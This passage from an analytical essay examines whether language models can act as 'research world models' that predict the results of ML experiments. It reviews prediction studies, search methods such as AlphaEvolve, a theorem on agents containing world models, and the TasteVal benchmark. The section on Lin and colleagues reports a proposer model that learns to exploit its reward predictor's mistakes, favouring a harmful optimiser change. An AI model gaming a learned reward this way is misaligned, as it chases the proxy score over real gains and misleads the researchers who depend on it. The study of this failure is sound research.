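Each part of this definition has a counterpart in LeCun's world model, *ŝₜ₊₁* = *W*(*sₜ*, *aₜ*):

| | LeCun's world model | Research world model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Present state, such as the positions of an arm and a cup | Environment: reference model, data, budget and evaluation |
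| Action | A movement of the arm | A change to the code or recipe |
| Prediction | The next state, in abstract form | The median gain, a single number |
| Past experience | Stored in the trained network | Stored in the trained network and in the record *H* |
| Use in planning | Find the actions that lead closest to a goal | Find the intervention with the highest predicted gain |

The main difference is that LeCun's model predicts a state, which a planner can feed back in to look several actions ahead. A predicted gain is only a number, and it doesn't describe the new model well enough to predict the effect of a second change. Wang and colleagues partly avoid this problem by measuring every intervention from the same reference and allowing one intervention to combine several edits. A researcher can then use the model to predict the effect of two changes together, but not which unexpected result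 would open up a new line of work. Liu's map would be more informative because it covers the whole course of training.

Predicting only the gain is still close to LeCun's advice to ignore unpredictable details. A training run ends with millions or billions of parameter values that nobody could predict individually, and the gain summarises the part that matters for the decision. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), different world models may represent different parts of the world at different levels of abstraction, depending on what is useful for prediction and decisions.

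The definition contains no physical terms. If it were applied to a robotics experiment, physical knowledge would help with the prediction, but a language model's training recipe has no physical object to represent. To be useful for choosing experiments, *M* needs to predict the gains from new interventions accurately. It might do this by matching patterns, without capturing how training works, which would make it a poor world model by the stricter standard that some researchers apply to models of planetary orbits.

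### What a prediction is worth

A predictor can be useful even when it is far from accurate. Suppose a researcher has 16 ideas whose gains follow a normal distribution. If she could run all 16, she could expect the best to beat the average idea by 1.77 standard deviations. But she can run only one, so she uses a model to rank the ideas and tries the top one.

Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, give a simple formula for this situation. On average, the top-ranked idea achieves √*R*² of the gain of the best idea, with both measured from the average. The reason is that one can write an idea's gain, in standard deviations, as

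*z* = *r* *p* + √(1 − *r*²) *e*

where *p* is the model's standardised prediction, *r* = √*R*² is its correlation with the real gains, and *e* is everything the model failed to foresee. The highest of 16 predictions is on average 1.77. The unforeseen part averages zero, because the researcher did not select for it, so the expected gain is 1.77*r*.

Bansal and colleagues measured an *R*² of 0.49 for the best language model they tested and 0.13 for the worst. The best model would pick an idea worth 0.7 × 1.77 = 1.24 standard deviations, and the worst would pick one worth 0.64. Running several ideas at random and keeping the best would instead give an average of 0.56 for two runs, 0.85 for three, 1.16 for five and 1.27 for six. The next table converts the difference into computing time, using the average of 65 H100-hours per experiment in Wang and colleagues' collection and the 407 hours for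 reinforcement learning on code.

| | *R*² = 0.49 | *R*² = 0.13 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain of the top-ranked idea | 1.24 | 0.64 |
| Random runs needed to match it | 5 to 6 | 2 to 3 |
| H100-hours saved at 65 per run | 260 to 325 | 65 to 130 |
| H100-hours saved at 407 per run | 1,628 to 2,035 | 407 to 814 |

At $3 per H100-hour, the better predictor saves roughly $800 to $1,000 on an average experiment and $4,900 to $6,100 on reinforcement learning.

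Prediction and measurement work even better together. If the researcher runs the better model's top three ideas and keeps the best, she can expect a gain of about 1.6 standard deviations, which would otherwise take 11 or 12 random runs. A larger pool of ideas also helps. The best of 100 ideas is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the better model's first choice would have an expected gain of 1.76, about the same as the best of 16 random runs. The worse model's first choice would have an expected gain of only 0.90, which would take three or four random runs. Language models can propose ideas very easily, and having more proposals increases the value of a good predictor much more than that of a bad one.

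These figures depend on several assumptions:

- The gains and predictions follow a normal distribution. If most ideas do nothing and one in a hundred is a breakthrough, everything depends on whether the model recognises the breakthrough, and *R*² says little about that.
- The model is as accurate on this pool as on the ideas in the test. Bansal and colleagues deliberately included ideas meant to make results worse. A pool of ideas that all look promising would probably be harder to rank.
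- Measurements are exact. In reality, the winner of several random runs may just have been lucky, which makes random search less effective than the figures suggest. Noise in the test results also makes a predictor look worse than it is.
- The alternative is random choice. A competent researcher does better than that, so replacing her judgement with the model's would save less.

The gains are also relative to the average idea, which may be harmful. If the average idea is one standard deviation worse than the old recipe, the better model's choice improves on the recipe by only 0.24 standard deviations, and the worse model's choice is 0.36 worse than the recipe. The researcher would discover the loss when she ran the experiment and could keep the old recipe, but she would have used up a run.

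### When search can replace prediction

If each run takes little enough time and compute, a researcher can try everything instead of predicting what will work. The best-known example is AlphaEvolve, an agent for designing algorithms that Google DeepMind announced in *AlphaEvolve* (2025). *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how it works. The system keeps a population of programs, each a possible solution to a problem. A language model modifies some of the better programs to create new candidates, and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, runs and scores each one. The system then uses the best ones to produce the next generation. According to Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science*, the language model proposes hundreds or thousands of modifications for a task.

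AlphaEvolve cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1 percent. It found better ways to divide up the matrices in an important calculation, which made that calculation 23 percent faster on average. The system did not have to predict a program's speed, because it could run the program and time it.

Wei calls AlphaEvolve a clever form of "guess-and-check". He thinks AI will solve any solvable problem if people agree on what a good solution is and a computer can check solutions within seconds, in large numbers, with little noise and on a continuous scale. His example is finding the smallest hexagon that will hold 11 hexagons of a given size. He adds that such a search needs to solve only one problem, so its method doesn't have to work on others.

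Small training runs come close to meeting these conditions. After Karpathy released his research agent, Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, let it work overnight on one of his company's models. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran 37 experiments and, by Lütke's account, improved performance by 19 percent.

The cost of a run determines how many ideas this approach can test. With random choice, 1,000 runs would find an idea 3.24 standard deviations above the average, far better than the predictor's choice from 16 or even 100. If each run takes ten minutes on one chip, the whole search takes 167 chip-hours. At 65 H100-hours per run, it would cost about $195,000, and at 407, $1.2 million. The returns also fall quickly, since doubling the random runs from 16 to 32 raises the expected best only from 1.77 to 2.07 standard deviations above the average. AlphaEvolve does better than random choice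 because it builds on its earlier successes, but it still has to run every evaluation.

Search works better than prediction when runs are quick and cheap and the score is reliable. It has a further advantage when no predictor would have identified the best solution in advance. Prediction is the better choice when each run is expensive or there is time for only a few, as with a frontier training run.

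The two approaches also overlap. A language model that proposes a sensible change has ruled out many useless ones, which is a kind of prediction. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, used small language models and needed millions of proposals, while AlphaEvolve uses stronger models and needs only thousands. A research world model can also learn from a search's record of what worked and what failed.

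### The theorem that general agents contain world models

The roboticist Rodney Brooks regarded internal models as mere optimisations and proposed that the world is its own best model. AlphaEvolve applies much the same principle to programs by running them instead of predicting what they will do. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) shows a limit to this principle by proving that any agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment, even if its designers never gave it one.

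Their environment consists of states, actions and the probability *P* that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. They make the following assumptions:

- There are finitely many states, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The probabilities do not change over time.
- The agent sees the full state and has at least two actions.
- The agent always makes the same choice in the same situation.
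- For every goal made up of at most *n* steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance.

The goals can include alternatives, such as "repair the machine or find an engineer". Richens and colleagues then show how to calculate an estimate *P̂* of each probability just by watching which goals the agent chooses to pursue. The error is at most

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) )

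The proof works like a series of bets. Suppose an action starts a training run with a certain setting, and the run crashes with probability 0.3. With its first action, the agent has to commit to one of two goals, "at most *k* of the next 100 runs crash" or "more than *k* crash". A good agent will choose "more than *k*" when *k* is 10 and "at most *k*" when *k* is 50. By offering this choice for every *k*, an observer can find where the agent switches. If it switches at around 30, the observer can infer that the crash rate is about 0.3.

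With *P* = 0.3 and *δ* = 0.1, the formula guarantees an error below about 0.22 for goals of 11 steps and 0.07 for goals of 101 steps. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events, relative to their probability. Suppose a random change improves a recipe 1 time in 35, as it did for Karpathy's agent. Even at 101 steps, the error could be 0.025, almost as large as the probability itself. An agent could therefore satisfy all the conditions and still estimate poorly how often this kind of experiment succeeds.

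Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action does not need such a model. It can choose the best action by knowing which is most likely to succeed, without knowing how likely each one is. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, they trained agents that broke the last condition by failing completely at some goals. The researchers could still recover the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

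Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided that *δ* is below one half. Otherwise an agent could choose between the two bets by tossing a coin, which would reveal nothing. He also extends it to agents that see only part of the state, though the goals must still refer to the true state. If they refer only to what the agent observes, it may succeed without knowing the true probabilities. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) assumes competence on average rather than at every goal, and derives only a partial world model.

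### What the theorem implies for a codebase

The theorem does not require a physical environment, so it can apply to an agent that works on training code. Some of its conditions fit quite well, since the agent can read the files and logs and can usually return to an earlier version of the code. But the agent can't recover the compute it has used. If the remaining compute budget is part of the state, the agent cannot reach every state from every other, and the proof no longer applies as it stands.

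The condition on competence is the most demanding. An agent that lowers one model's validation loss has shown that it can achieve one goal, and the theorem does not imply that it has a world model. The same is true of AlphaEvolve when it works on a single problem. Trial and error can also achieve many goals without any prediction. If the goal is to reach a certain state eventually, and every state is reachable, an agent that acts at random will get there. Cifuentes points out that, in the proof, moving at random is optimal after the first choice because the agent is not penalized for taking a long time. He expects that adding a penalty could make the result false.

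The bets in the proof therefore resemble research decisions in which the researcher has to commit to one option before seeing any results. A company faces this kind of decision when it chooses the recipe for a frontier training run, unlike an agent tuning a small model overnight. The theorem supports Liu's claim for an agent that can make many different commitments of this kind well, but it doesn't show that every useful research agent needs a research world model.

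The result also doesn't show that the agent needs a separate component like LeCun's. Richens and colleagues proved that the agent's choices contain the information, and they say explicitly that this does not mean the agent uses it to plan. They take the result as a reason to build world models deliberately, since general agents can't avoid learning them. But the result applies to language models as much as to any other design. If a language model agent were competent at a wide range of long goals in a codebase, it would have to contain a model of that codebase, even if it had never observed physical events.

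The model may not have to be complete. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that an agent generally cannot be competent at everything in a very large world, and that a more limited agent has to learn only the transitions that matter for its goals. For an automated researcher, those would include the effects of the changes it might seriously consider, which are a tiny fraction of all possible edits to the code.

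## How well language models predict the results of experiments

Researchers can test a language model's experimental intuition by asking it to predict the effect of a change and comparing its prediction with the result of a real run. Several groups did this in 2025 and 2026, and their results bear on LeCun's claim that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the outcome of their actions.

### Choosing the better of two ideas

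Early tests measured only whether a model could predict which of two ideas would work better. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of competing methods from conference papers. The winner was the method that did better on more of the paper's benchmarks. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 (trained it further) on 6,000 older pairs and added a tool that finds and summarises related papers. This system picked the winner in 77 percent of 1,585 newer pairs. It could not have remembered the answers, because at least one idea in every test pair came out after GPT-4.1's training data ended.

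Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored about 52 percent, and Wen and colleagues concluded that ordinary models do no better than guessing. This may understate the models' ability, because the researchers asked about each pair twice, with the order of the ideas reversed, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. A model that guessed independently each time would pick the winner in both orders only 25 percent of the time. GPT-4.1 could therefore have some ability to predict results, with its score lowered by a tendency to favour whichever idea comes first.

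Wen and colleagues also had 25 specialists in language processing judge 45 of the pairs, with five voting on each. The majority vote was right for 22 pairs (48.9 percent) and the fine-tuned system for 29 (64.4 percent). A difference of seven pairs is weak evidence that the system is better, especially since the specialists spent an average of only nine minutes per pair. The result is better evidence that the task is hard for people, since even using the most accurate specialist on each topic, chosen after the fact, would have raised the human score to only 27. On 33 pairs from unpublished projects, the system was right 21 times, which could also happen by guessing.

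In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models compare finished programs instead of ideas. Over 18,438 comparisons, models given a checked report about the data picked the better program 61.5 percent of the time. An agent that predicted results first and then verified its predictions converged six times as fast as agents that ran everything, and it scored 6 percent higher. This suggests that even a modest advantage over guessing can be useful. But neither test had models predict how much better the winner would be, which a researcher needs to know before using hundreds of H100-hours on it.

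### Predicting the size of an effect

Bansal and colleagues asked language models to predict experimental results as numbers. They took eight tasks from MLE-bench, a collection of past competitions from the website Kaggle, and started each task with a program that would have ranked near the middle of the competition. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 each proposed four changes to this program, then two further changes to each of the four resulting programs. This made 12 changes per model and task, or 288 in all, of which 269 gave usable results. The models were told to improve the score with half of the changes and, for the other half, to find changes that a competent researcher might propose in good faith but that would make the score worse.

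Five models then predicted the new score. Their input included the task, the current program and its score, the idea, and the exact code change, but no record of other experiments. Because the tasks are scored differently, Bansal and colleagues divided each score change by the standard deviation of the real score changes on that task.

| Model | *R*² | Predicted change per unit of real change | Real change per unit of predicted change | Right direction |
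|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 69% |

About 43 percent of the ideas improved the score, so always predicting no improvement would have gotten the direction right about 57 percent of the time. Even Kimi K3 did better. The models were more accurate when Bansal and colleagues left out ideas with very small effects, whose direction may depend on chance.

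Bansal and colleagues report that every model underestimates large changes. An idea that really improved the score by 2 standard deviations received an average prediction of about 1.2 from Opus 5.5 and 0.5 from Kimi K3. This is true, but a good forecaster should do the same. Someone who can foresee only half of what decides an outcome ought to make predictions that vary less than the outcomes do. If *b* is the predicted change per unit of real change, then the real change per unit of predicted change is

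*R*² / *b*

which for Opus 5.5 is 0.49 / 0.61, or 0.80. Each extra standard deviation of improvement that Opus 5.5 predicted was therefore worth only 0.8 in reality. The ratio is below 1 for all five models, so a researcher who uses their predictions should scale them down, although the phrase "underestimates large changes" suggests the opposite.

Individual cases show that the models use several kinds of knowledge. In one task, a program had to predict whether people who asked strangers online for a free pizza would get one. Fable 5.1 proposed adding a column with the giver's username, where known. Only successful requests have a giver, so the column reveals much of the answer, and the score rose by 2.75 standard deviations. Opus 5.5 predicted a rise of 2.96 and Kimi K3 a fall of 0.54. Predicting this result correctly requires understanding what the column means, but hardly any knowledge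 of how models train. Opus 5.5 did worse on a question about training itself. GPT-6 Astra, told to make a dog-breed classifier worse, suggested a tenfold increase in the penalty that keeps its parameters small. Opus 5.5 predicted a fall of 1.29, but the score rose by 1.00.

Accuracy also varied greatly between tasks. Opus 5.5 had an *R*² of 0.94 on classifying abusive comments and 0.39 on dog breeds, while GPT-6 Astra ranged from 0.81 on a table of numbers to 0.02 on identifying leaves. With about 34 ideas per task, one or two extreme results can change these figures a lot. The two hardest tasks for Opus 5.5 both involved images, but two tasks are too few to show why. Language models may understand the visible world poorly, for example, or image networks may be harder for anyone to predict.

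More reasoning before answering improved the predictions of the three strongest models. Between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, *R*² rose from 0.35 to 0.49 for Opus 5.5, from 0.31 to 0.41 for Fable 5.1 and from 0.28 to 0.38 for GPT-6 Astra. More reasoning made little difference to the other two models. Bansal and colleagues also found that the models did not favour their own ideas. In a separate set of 66 ideas that two models each implemented, 58 gave nearly the same result both times, so a written idea usually determines its outcome.

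The study's main weakness is that Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once. Part of every measured change is therefore luck, and nobody knows what *R*² a perfect forecaster could have reached. The runs were also short, with a limit of 15 minutes each. People have discussed these competitions online for years, so a model may sometimes have remembered what worked.

### Adding records of past experiments

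Human researchers have usually seen some earlier results when they predict the outcome of a new experiment. Wang and colleagues tested how such results affect Claude Opus 5's predictions by including records of past experiments in its input, without retraining it. They measured success by the Spearman correlation between the predicted and real rankings of the experiments, which is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

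The next table shows the results when the records came from the same research environment as the new experiments. For comparison, it includes a simple statistical method called nearest neighbours, which finds the past experiments most similar to the new one and predicts their median gain.

| Environment | Records | Opus 5 without records | Nearest neighbours | Opus 5 with records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
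| Training a small language model (OLMo3-100M) | 320 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Training a diffusion language model | 536 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Further training on mathematics | 180 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Reinforcement learning on code | 34 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| Settings for running a finished model | 457 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Mean | | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.77 |

Nearest neighbours beat Opus 5 in four of the five environments when Opus 5 had no records, so part of the benefit of records comes from having already tried something similar. But Opus 5 with records beat nearest neighbours in all five, so it did more than look up the closest match. The result for reinforcement learning is impressive given that Opus 5 had only 34 records. At the average cost in that environment, 34 experiments use about 13,800 H100-hours, or $41,000.

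A laboratory starting work on a new model has no records for it, so Wang and colleagues also tested whether records from other environments help. They used five small language models with different designs or training recipes, and took each in turn as the target. Opus 5 received 244 records from the other four models and ranked 71 new changes to the target.

| Target | Opus 5 without records | Nearest neighbours | Opus 5 with records from elsewhere |
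|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo3-100M | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| OLMo3-190M | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Marin | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Nanochat | 0.57 | −0.17 | 0.71 |
| Mean | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.73 |

The improvement from using other environments' records is smaller than from using records from the same environment, and for OLMo3-190M and Marin it is within the margin of error. The five environments are also very similar, since each involves training language models of 100 to 190 million parameters and scoring them on the same ten tests. Wang and colleagues did not test, for example, whether records of pretraining help predict the results of reinforcement learning.

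The nearest-neighbours method did worse on every target than Opus 5 did without any records, and on Nanochat its ranking was slightly worse than random. One of its mistakes there concerned Muon, an optimiser (the rule for how each training step changes the parameters). Most similar changes in the other environments had improved the model, so the method predicted an improvement of 0.018 bits per byte of text, a measure of validation loss. But Nanochat's standard recipe already uses Muon, so the proposed change could not bring the same benefit, and it made the model worse by 0.036. Opus 5 without any records predicted that the model would get worse by 0.035, since it could take into account what the recipe already contained. Nearest neighbours made the same mistake as Liu's friend in computer vision, by matching descriptions of changes that meant different things in different recipes.

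### Choosing which experiments to run

A good overall ranking doesn't guarantee that the best ideas are at the top. Wang and colleagues therefore had each method choose 3 experiments from pools of 16, and measured the regret:

regret = best gain in the pool − best gain among the three chosen

Giving Opus 5 records from the same environment reduced its regret by an average of 58 percent, and giving it records from other environments reduced it by 52 percent. Nearest neighbours still did better for inference settings, with a regret of 1.6 tokens per second, compared with 2.5 for Opus 5 with records.

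These percentages correspond to small absolute differences for the five small language models. Average regret was 0.0111 bits per byte with random choice, 0.0025 with Opus 5 without records, and 0.0012 with Opus 5 given records from elsewhere. When Wang and colleagues trained the same reference recipe three times, the standard deviation of its score was between 0.003 and 0.006, depending on the environment. Most of the improvement over random choice came from what Opus 5 already knew, and the further gain from records was smaller than this variation between runs. In reinforcement learning on code, by contrast, 34 records reduced the regret from 2.2 to 0.8 percentage points.

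Records from elsewhere were least helpful for choosing experiments on Marin, where they left regret practically unchanged (0.00074 without them and 0.00079 with them) and made the order of the top three slightly worse. They were least helpful for ranking all the changes on OLMo3-190M, where the correlation rose by only 0.06 and the average error of the predicted gains increased. However, they improved the choice of experiments on OLMo3-190M, reducing regret from 0.0016 to 0.0006.

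Wang and colleagues also simulated a longer project on OLMo3-100M. In each of eight rounds, the predictor received 16 new ideas, chose three to run, and added the results to its records. After eight rounds, the best gain was 15.8 percent larger when the predictor started with 244 records from the same environment than when it started with none. It was 11.6 percent larger when the predictor started with records from other environments. The simulation used experiments whose results were already known, so the predictor's choices could not influence which ideas came next, though they would in a real project.

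### Models trained on experimental results

Another approach is to train a model specifically to predict results. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small, 4-billion-parameter model on 497,056 programs that AI agents had written for 17 MLE-bench tasks, along with the output from running each one. More than half of the programs had crashed. Given a new program, the trained model predicts its entire output, including any error message, the training log and the final score.

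On 1,700 new programs for the same tasks, the trained model's predicted output matched the real one 77.9 percent of the time. The best of the much larger untrained models reached 41.1 percent and used at least 13 times as much computing per prediction. For the final score alone, the trained model was within 5 percent of the real value in 78.1 percent of cases and the larger model in 18.6 percent. However, copying the score of the most similar training program would have been right in 55.6 percent of cases. Much of the trained model's advantage on scores therefore came from learning the usual scores for each task.

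The language model predicted every syntax error, because these are visible in the code. It was worst at predicting which programs would run out of time. That requires estimating how long training will take from the size of the dataset and the model being trained.

Ko and colleagues then let an agent use these predictions to compare four candidate programs at every step. The agent's solutions ranked on average at the 45th percentile of human competitors without the predictor, and between the 47th and 52nd with it, depending on which of five search strategies the agent used. Only the largest gain clearly exceeded the statistical error. In another version, the agent ran a program only when the predictor's confidence was low or it predicted a new best score. This reduced the time spent running programs by 30 to 40 percent, and the best strategy reached the 55th percentile.

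The predictor had seen thousands of programs for every task in the main test, which weakens the result. When Ko and colleagues left three tasks out of the training data, its accuracy on them was 53.3 percent, against 42.1 percent for the best larger model. It was still ahead, but it had lost most of its original lead. The predictor had learned something general about how programs fail, but much of what it had learned was specific to 17 competitions.

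Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, studied a decision that researchers face after a run has started, which is whether to let it finish. They collected 682 real training runs. A forecaster sees the first 20 percent of a run's curve together with its settings, description and code, and has to predict the rest. They compared its error with the error from assuming that the last observed value will never change:

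skill = 1 − (error of the forecast / error from repeating the last value)

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1. A negative skill means the forecaster would have done better to predict no change.

On pretraining runs, whose loss curves are smooth, the best curve-fitting program had a skill of 0.66 using only the curve. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.70. Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned a model with 9 billion parameters on 8,727 public runs, and it scored 0.73. Some of its training runs were related to the test runs, which could have inflated the result. But a smaller version scored 0.72 on 129 runs created later, compared with 0.64 for curve fitting. A conventional statistical method trained on past runs did better still, scoring 0.76, so forecasting smooth curves doesn't require a language model.

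Reinforcement learning was much harder to predict. Its curves, which show the reward a model earns for its attempts, are noisy. Claude Opus 5 had a skill of 0.43 and curve fitting only 0.13. The fine-tuned model scored −0.32, worse than the −0.03 it scored when trained on only 918 runs. Much of the added data came from pretraining, which may have hurt the model by teaching it to expect smooth curves. Zhao and colleagues later trained another model that scored 0.22 on a different set of reinforcement learning runs, so the failure may not be permanent. None of the methods reliably predicted when a run would fail.

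The most relevant test for a research world model used a change whose effects were not yet visible. Zhao and colleagues trained 72 small language models, and after the first fifth of training, they stopped updating the part that represents words in half of them. Given descriptions of the runs and the early loss curves, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each correctly predicted which of two runs would end with the lower loss in all 36 pairs. Picking the run that was ahead at the time would have been right in 46 percent of pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol also predicted that the change would raise the loss by 0.098, close to the actual 0.116. But all 36 pairs tested the same change under different settings, so the result is closer to one correct prediction than to 36. It is also not very surprising that freezing part of a network makes it perform worse.

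Such forecasts can already save computing on some experiments. Zhao and colleagues replayed ten groups of pretraining runs in which researchers had tried different settings. Continuing only the run that GPT-5.6 Sol predicted would do best gave nearly the best final loss. This took about a third less computing than continuing enough of the early leaders to get an equally good result. On fine-tuning and reinforcement learning runs, using the forecasts worked no better than continuing the early leaders.

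### Using predictions to train a better researcher

Lin and colleagues used predictions to train a model to propose better experiments. Ordinary reinforcement learning would have required running about 25,600 proposed experiments. At 45 GPU-hours each, these would have taken about 1.15 million GPU-hours and cost more than $16 million. Lin and colleagues instead rewarded the proposer, the 27-billion-parameter model Qwen3.8-27B, according to the gains that OpenAI's GPT-6-sol predicted. GPT-6-sol received no additional training, but its input included 100 real results.

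The danger is that the proposer will learn to exploit the predictor's mistakes. One can write the average real gain of its proposals as

average real gain = average predicted gain + average of (real gain − predicted gain)

Training increases the first term on the right, but the second term can fall at the same time because the proposals that earn the highest rewards include those the predictor overestimates most.

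When Lin and colleagues kept the 100 records fixed, the share of proposal pairs that the predictor ordered correctly fell from 72 percent early in training to 37 percent by the end, which is worse than chance. In one case, it predicted that a harmful change to Nanochat's optimiser would help, and proposals of this type grew from 30 to 79 percent of those for Nanochat. When Lin and colleagues instead paused several times to run the proposals that the predictor rated highest and added the real results to its records, it still ordered 61 percent of pairs correctly at the end, and the harmful optimiser change fell to 8 percent of proposals for Nanochat.

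After training with 200 real runs in total, the proposer's ideas improved ordinary language models by an average of 0.017 bits per byte, whereas before training they had made the models worse by 0.008. GPT-6-sol's proposals improved them by 0.0065, and adding 300 real results to its input did not increase the gain. So a model can use records to judge proposals without becoming better at making them. When Lin and colleagues excluded all Qwen3 models from the proposer's training, its ideas still improved those models by an average of 0.054, compared with 0.022 for GPT-6-sol with records.

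Still, 39 percent of the trained model's proposals for ordinary language models made those models worse. Updating the records mattered less to the outcome than one might expect from the predictor's collapse. A version that started with 200 records and never updated them achieved an average gain of 0.0148. However, this comparison was made before the end of the longer experiment, and the fixed predictor kept getting worse afterward.

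### A fixed flaw or a shortage of records

Premise 4 of the argument from digital work is that language models lack a physical world model and a body. LeCun's broader complaint is that they have poor foresight, which would be a more serious problem for automated research. If poor foresight were a fixed flaw of language models, giving a trained model more records should make little difference to its predictions.

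Wang and colleagues compared 13 language models on OLMo3-100M, with and without 320 records from the same environment. Without records, the correlations ranged from −0.36 to 0.62. With records, they ranged from 0.64 to 0.90, so the weakest model with records did better than the strongest without them. Reasoning for longer helped much less. Raising Opus 5 from its lowest to its highest reasoning setting increased its correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, whereas adding the records at the lowest setting increased it to 0.89. This comparison covers one environment with an unusually good supply of records. Bansal and colleagues found a larger benefit from reasoning, but their models had no records.

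Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in forecasting runs. Showing GPT-5.6 Sol the complete curves of three related runs cut its error on loss curves by 39 percent. The benefit grew when the runs were drawn from a larger collection, because it contained closer matches. They also let models work as agents for up to 20 turns, in which they could run code and, in one version, search the literature. These agents cost 2 to 18 times as much as a single answer and raised skill by at most 0.11.

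A shortage of records therefore explains much of the models' failure to predict results, as Liu suspected, but it doesn't explain all of it. The Muon case shows that records can mislead a predictor that doesn't understand the recipe they came from, and the models differed greatly in how well they could predict results without any records. Adding public runs made Zhao and colleagues' fine-tuned model worse on reinforcement learning. No predictor could eliminate all of the remaining error, because identical experiments give different results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) estimated this unavoidable error for 1,173 experiments and found that models have closed about half the gap between the error of a naive guess and the unavoidable error.

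None of the predictors had a body, and apart from the image tasks, hardly any of the experiments concerned the physical world. Their successes are good evidence that a useful world model of research can exist without a model of the physical world. LeCun could reply that these predictions aren't planning, since nobody in these studies asked a model to predict the result of a long sequence of changes. Bansal and colleagues list predicting such sequences as future work.

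The bigger gap in the evidence is that Wang and colleagues experimented only on small models. The language models trained from scratch had fewer than 200 million parameters, and the largest model overall had about 7 billion. OLMo3-190M comes closest to testing prediction across sizes, because the records included experiments on a smaller model from the same family. The correlation improved least for OLMo3-190M, although it was already fairly high, and that model is only twice the size of the smaller one. The step to a frontier model is much larger. Companies can't easily collect enough records to fill this gap, because they complete only a few frontier runs.

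There is also little evidence on how well language models predict the results of unusual ideas. Most of the changes in these studies were ordinary, such as a different optimiser or an extra column of data, and the models had read about similar attempts or had records of them. Lin and colleagues' predictor became unreliable when the proposals became less like those in its records, and it needed new experiments to recover. An idea as original as the transformer would differ more from past work than any of those proposals did, and no study has tested whether a language model would recognise the value of such an idea before anyone tested it.

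## What automated researchers have achieved so far

Besides predicting the results of individual experiments, a researcher has to choose a series of experiments, learn from each one, and end up with something that works. In 2026 several groups measured how well AI systems do this, in settings ranging from one agent with a single chip to the whole of Anthropic.

### TasteVal

In October 2026, Jaffe and Sherburn published results from TasteVal, eight research tasks meant to measure research taste separately from programming skill. They define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. TasteVal doesn't test the ability to pick problems, because each task supplies one.

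The tasks include selecting training text, training language models and predicting which answers people prefer. Jaffe and Sherburn keep them secret so that solutions can't end up in the training data of future models, but they published one they decided not to use. In it, the researcher has about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages and must choose 500 million of them for training a small language model. The score is the model's loss averaged equally across the languages. The pool contains 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu. Giving each language an equal share would mean using the Zulu text more than four times, and the researcher has to work out whether that is better than using less Zulu.

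The model under test describes each experiment in words and never writes the code. A coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, implements the experiment on one H100 and reports the results. A second AI system rejects descriptions that are too vague or that dictate the code, and a third makes sure that the coding agent's reports contain no research advice. The model can then propose more experiments until it has used 40 H100-hours or 120 hours have passed. Each model made six attempts at each task.

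Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Nvidia. They paid the experts to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the relevant field. The experts then worked with the same coding agent and budgets, but without AI help in designing experiments. The baseline for each task was the best human attempt, which is a higher standard than a typical expert's performance.

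### The compute multiplier

TasteVal's main measure is the compute multiplier, which is how many times less experimental computing a researcher needs than the human expert to reach the same score. Two runs rarely finish with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the lower of the two final scores, *s*:

compute multiplier = *Cₑ*(*s*) / *Cₘ*(*s*)

where *Cₑ* is the expert's computing time and *Cₘ* the model's. For the better run, this is the time at which it first reached *s*. For the other run, it is the full 40 hours.

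In their example, a naive solution scores 0 and the expert finishes at 1. The model reaches 1 after 20 hours and finishes at 1.5. Its compute multiplier is 40 / 20, or 2. They also report a performance multiplier, which compares only the final scores and would be 1.5 here. They average compute multipliers using the geometric mean, so being twice as fast on one task and half as fast on another averages to 1. They compare older and newer models with the experts indirectly, through other models of similar ability.

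| Researcher | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15 to 4.37 | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75 to 3.70 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77 to 3.02 | 1.13 |
| Best human expert on each task | 1.00 | | 1.00 |
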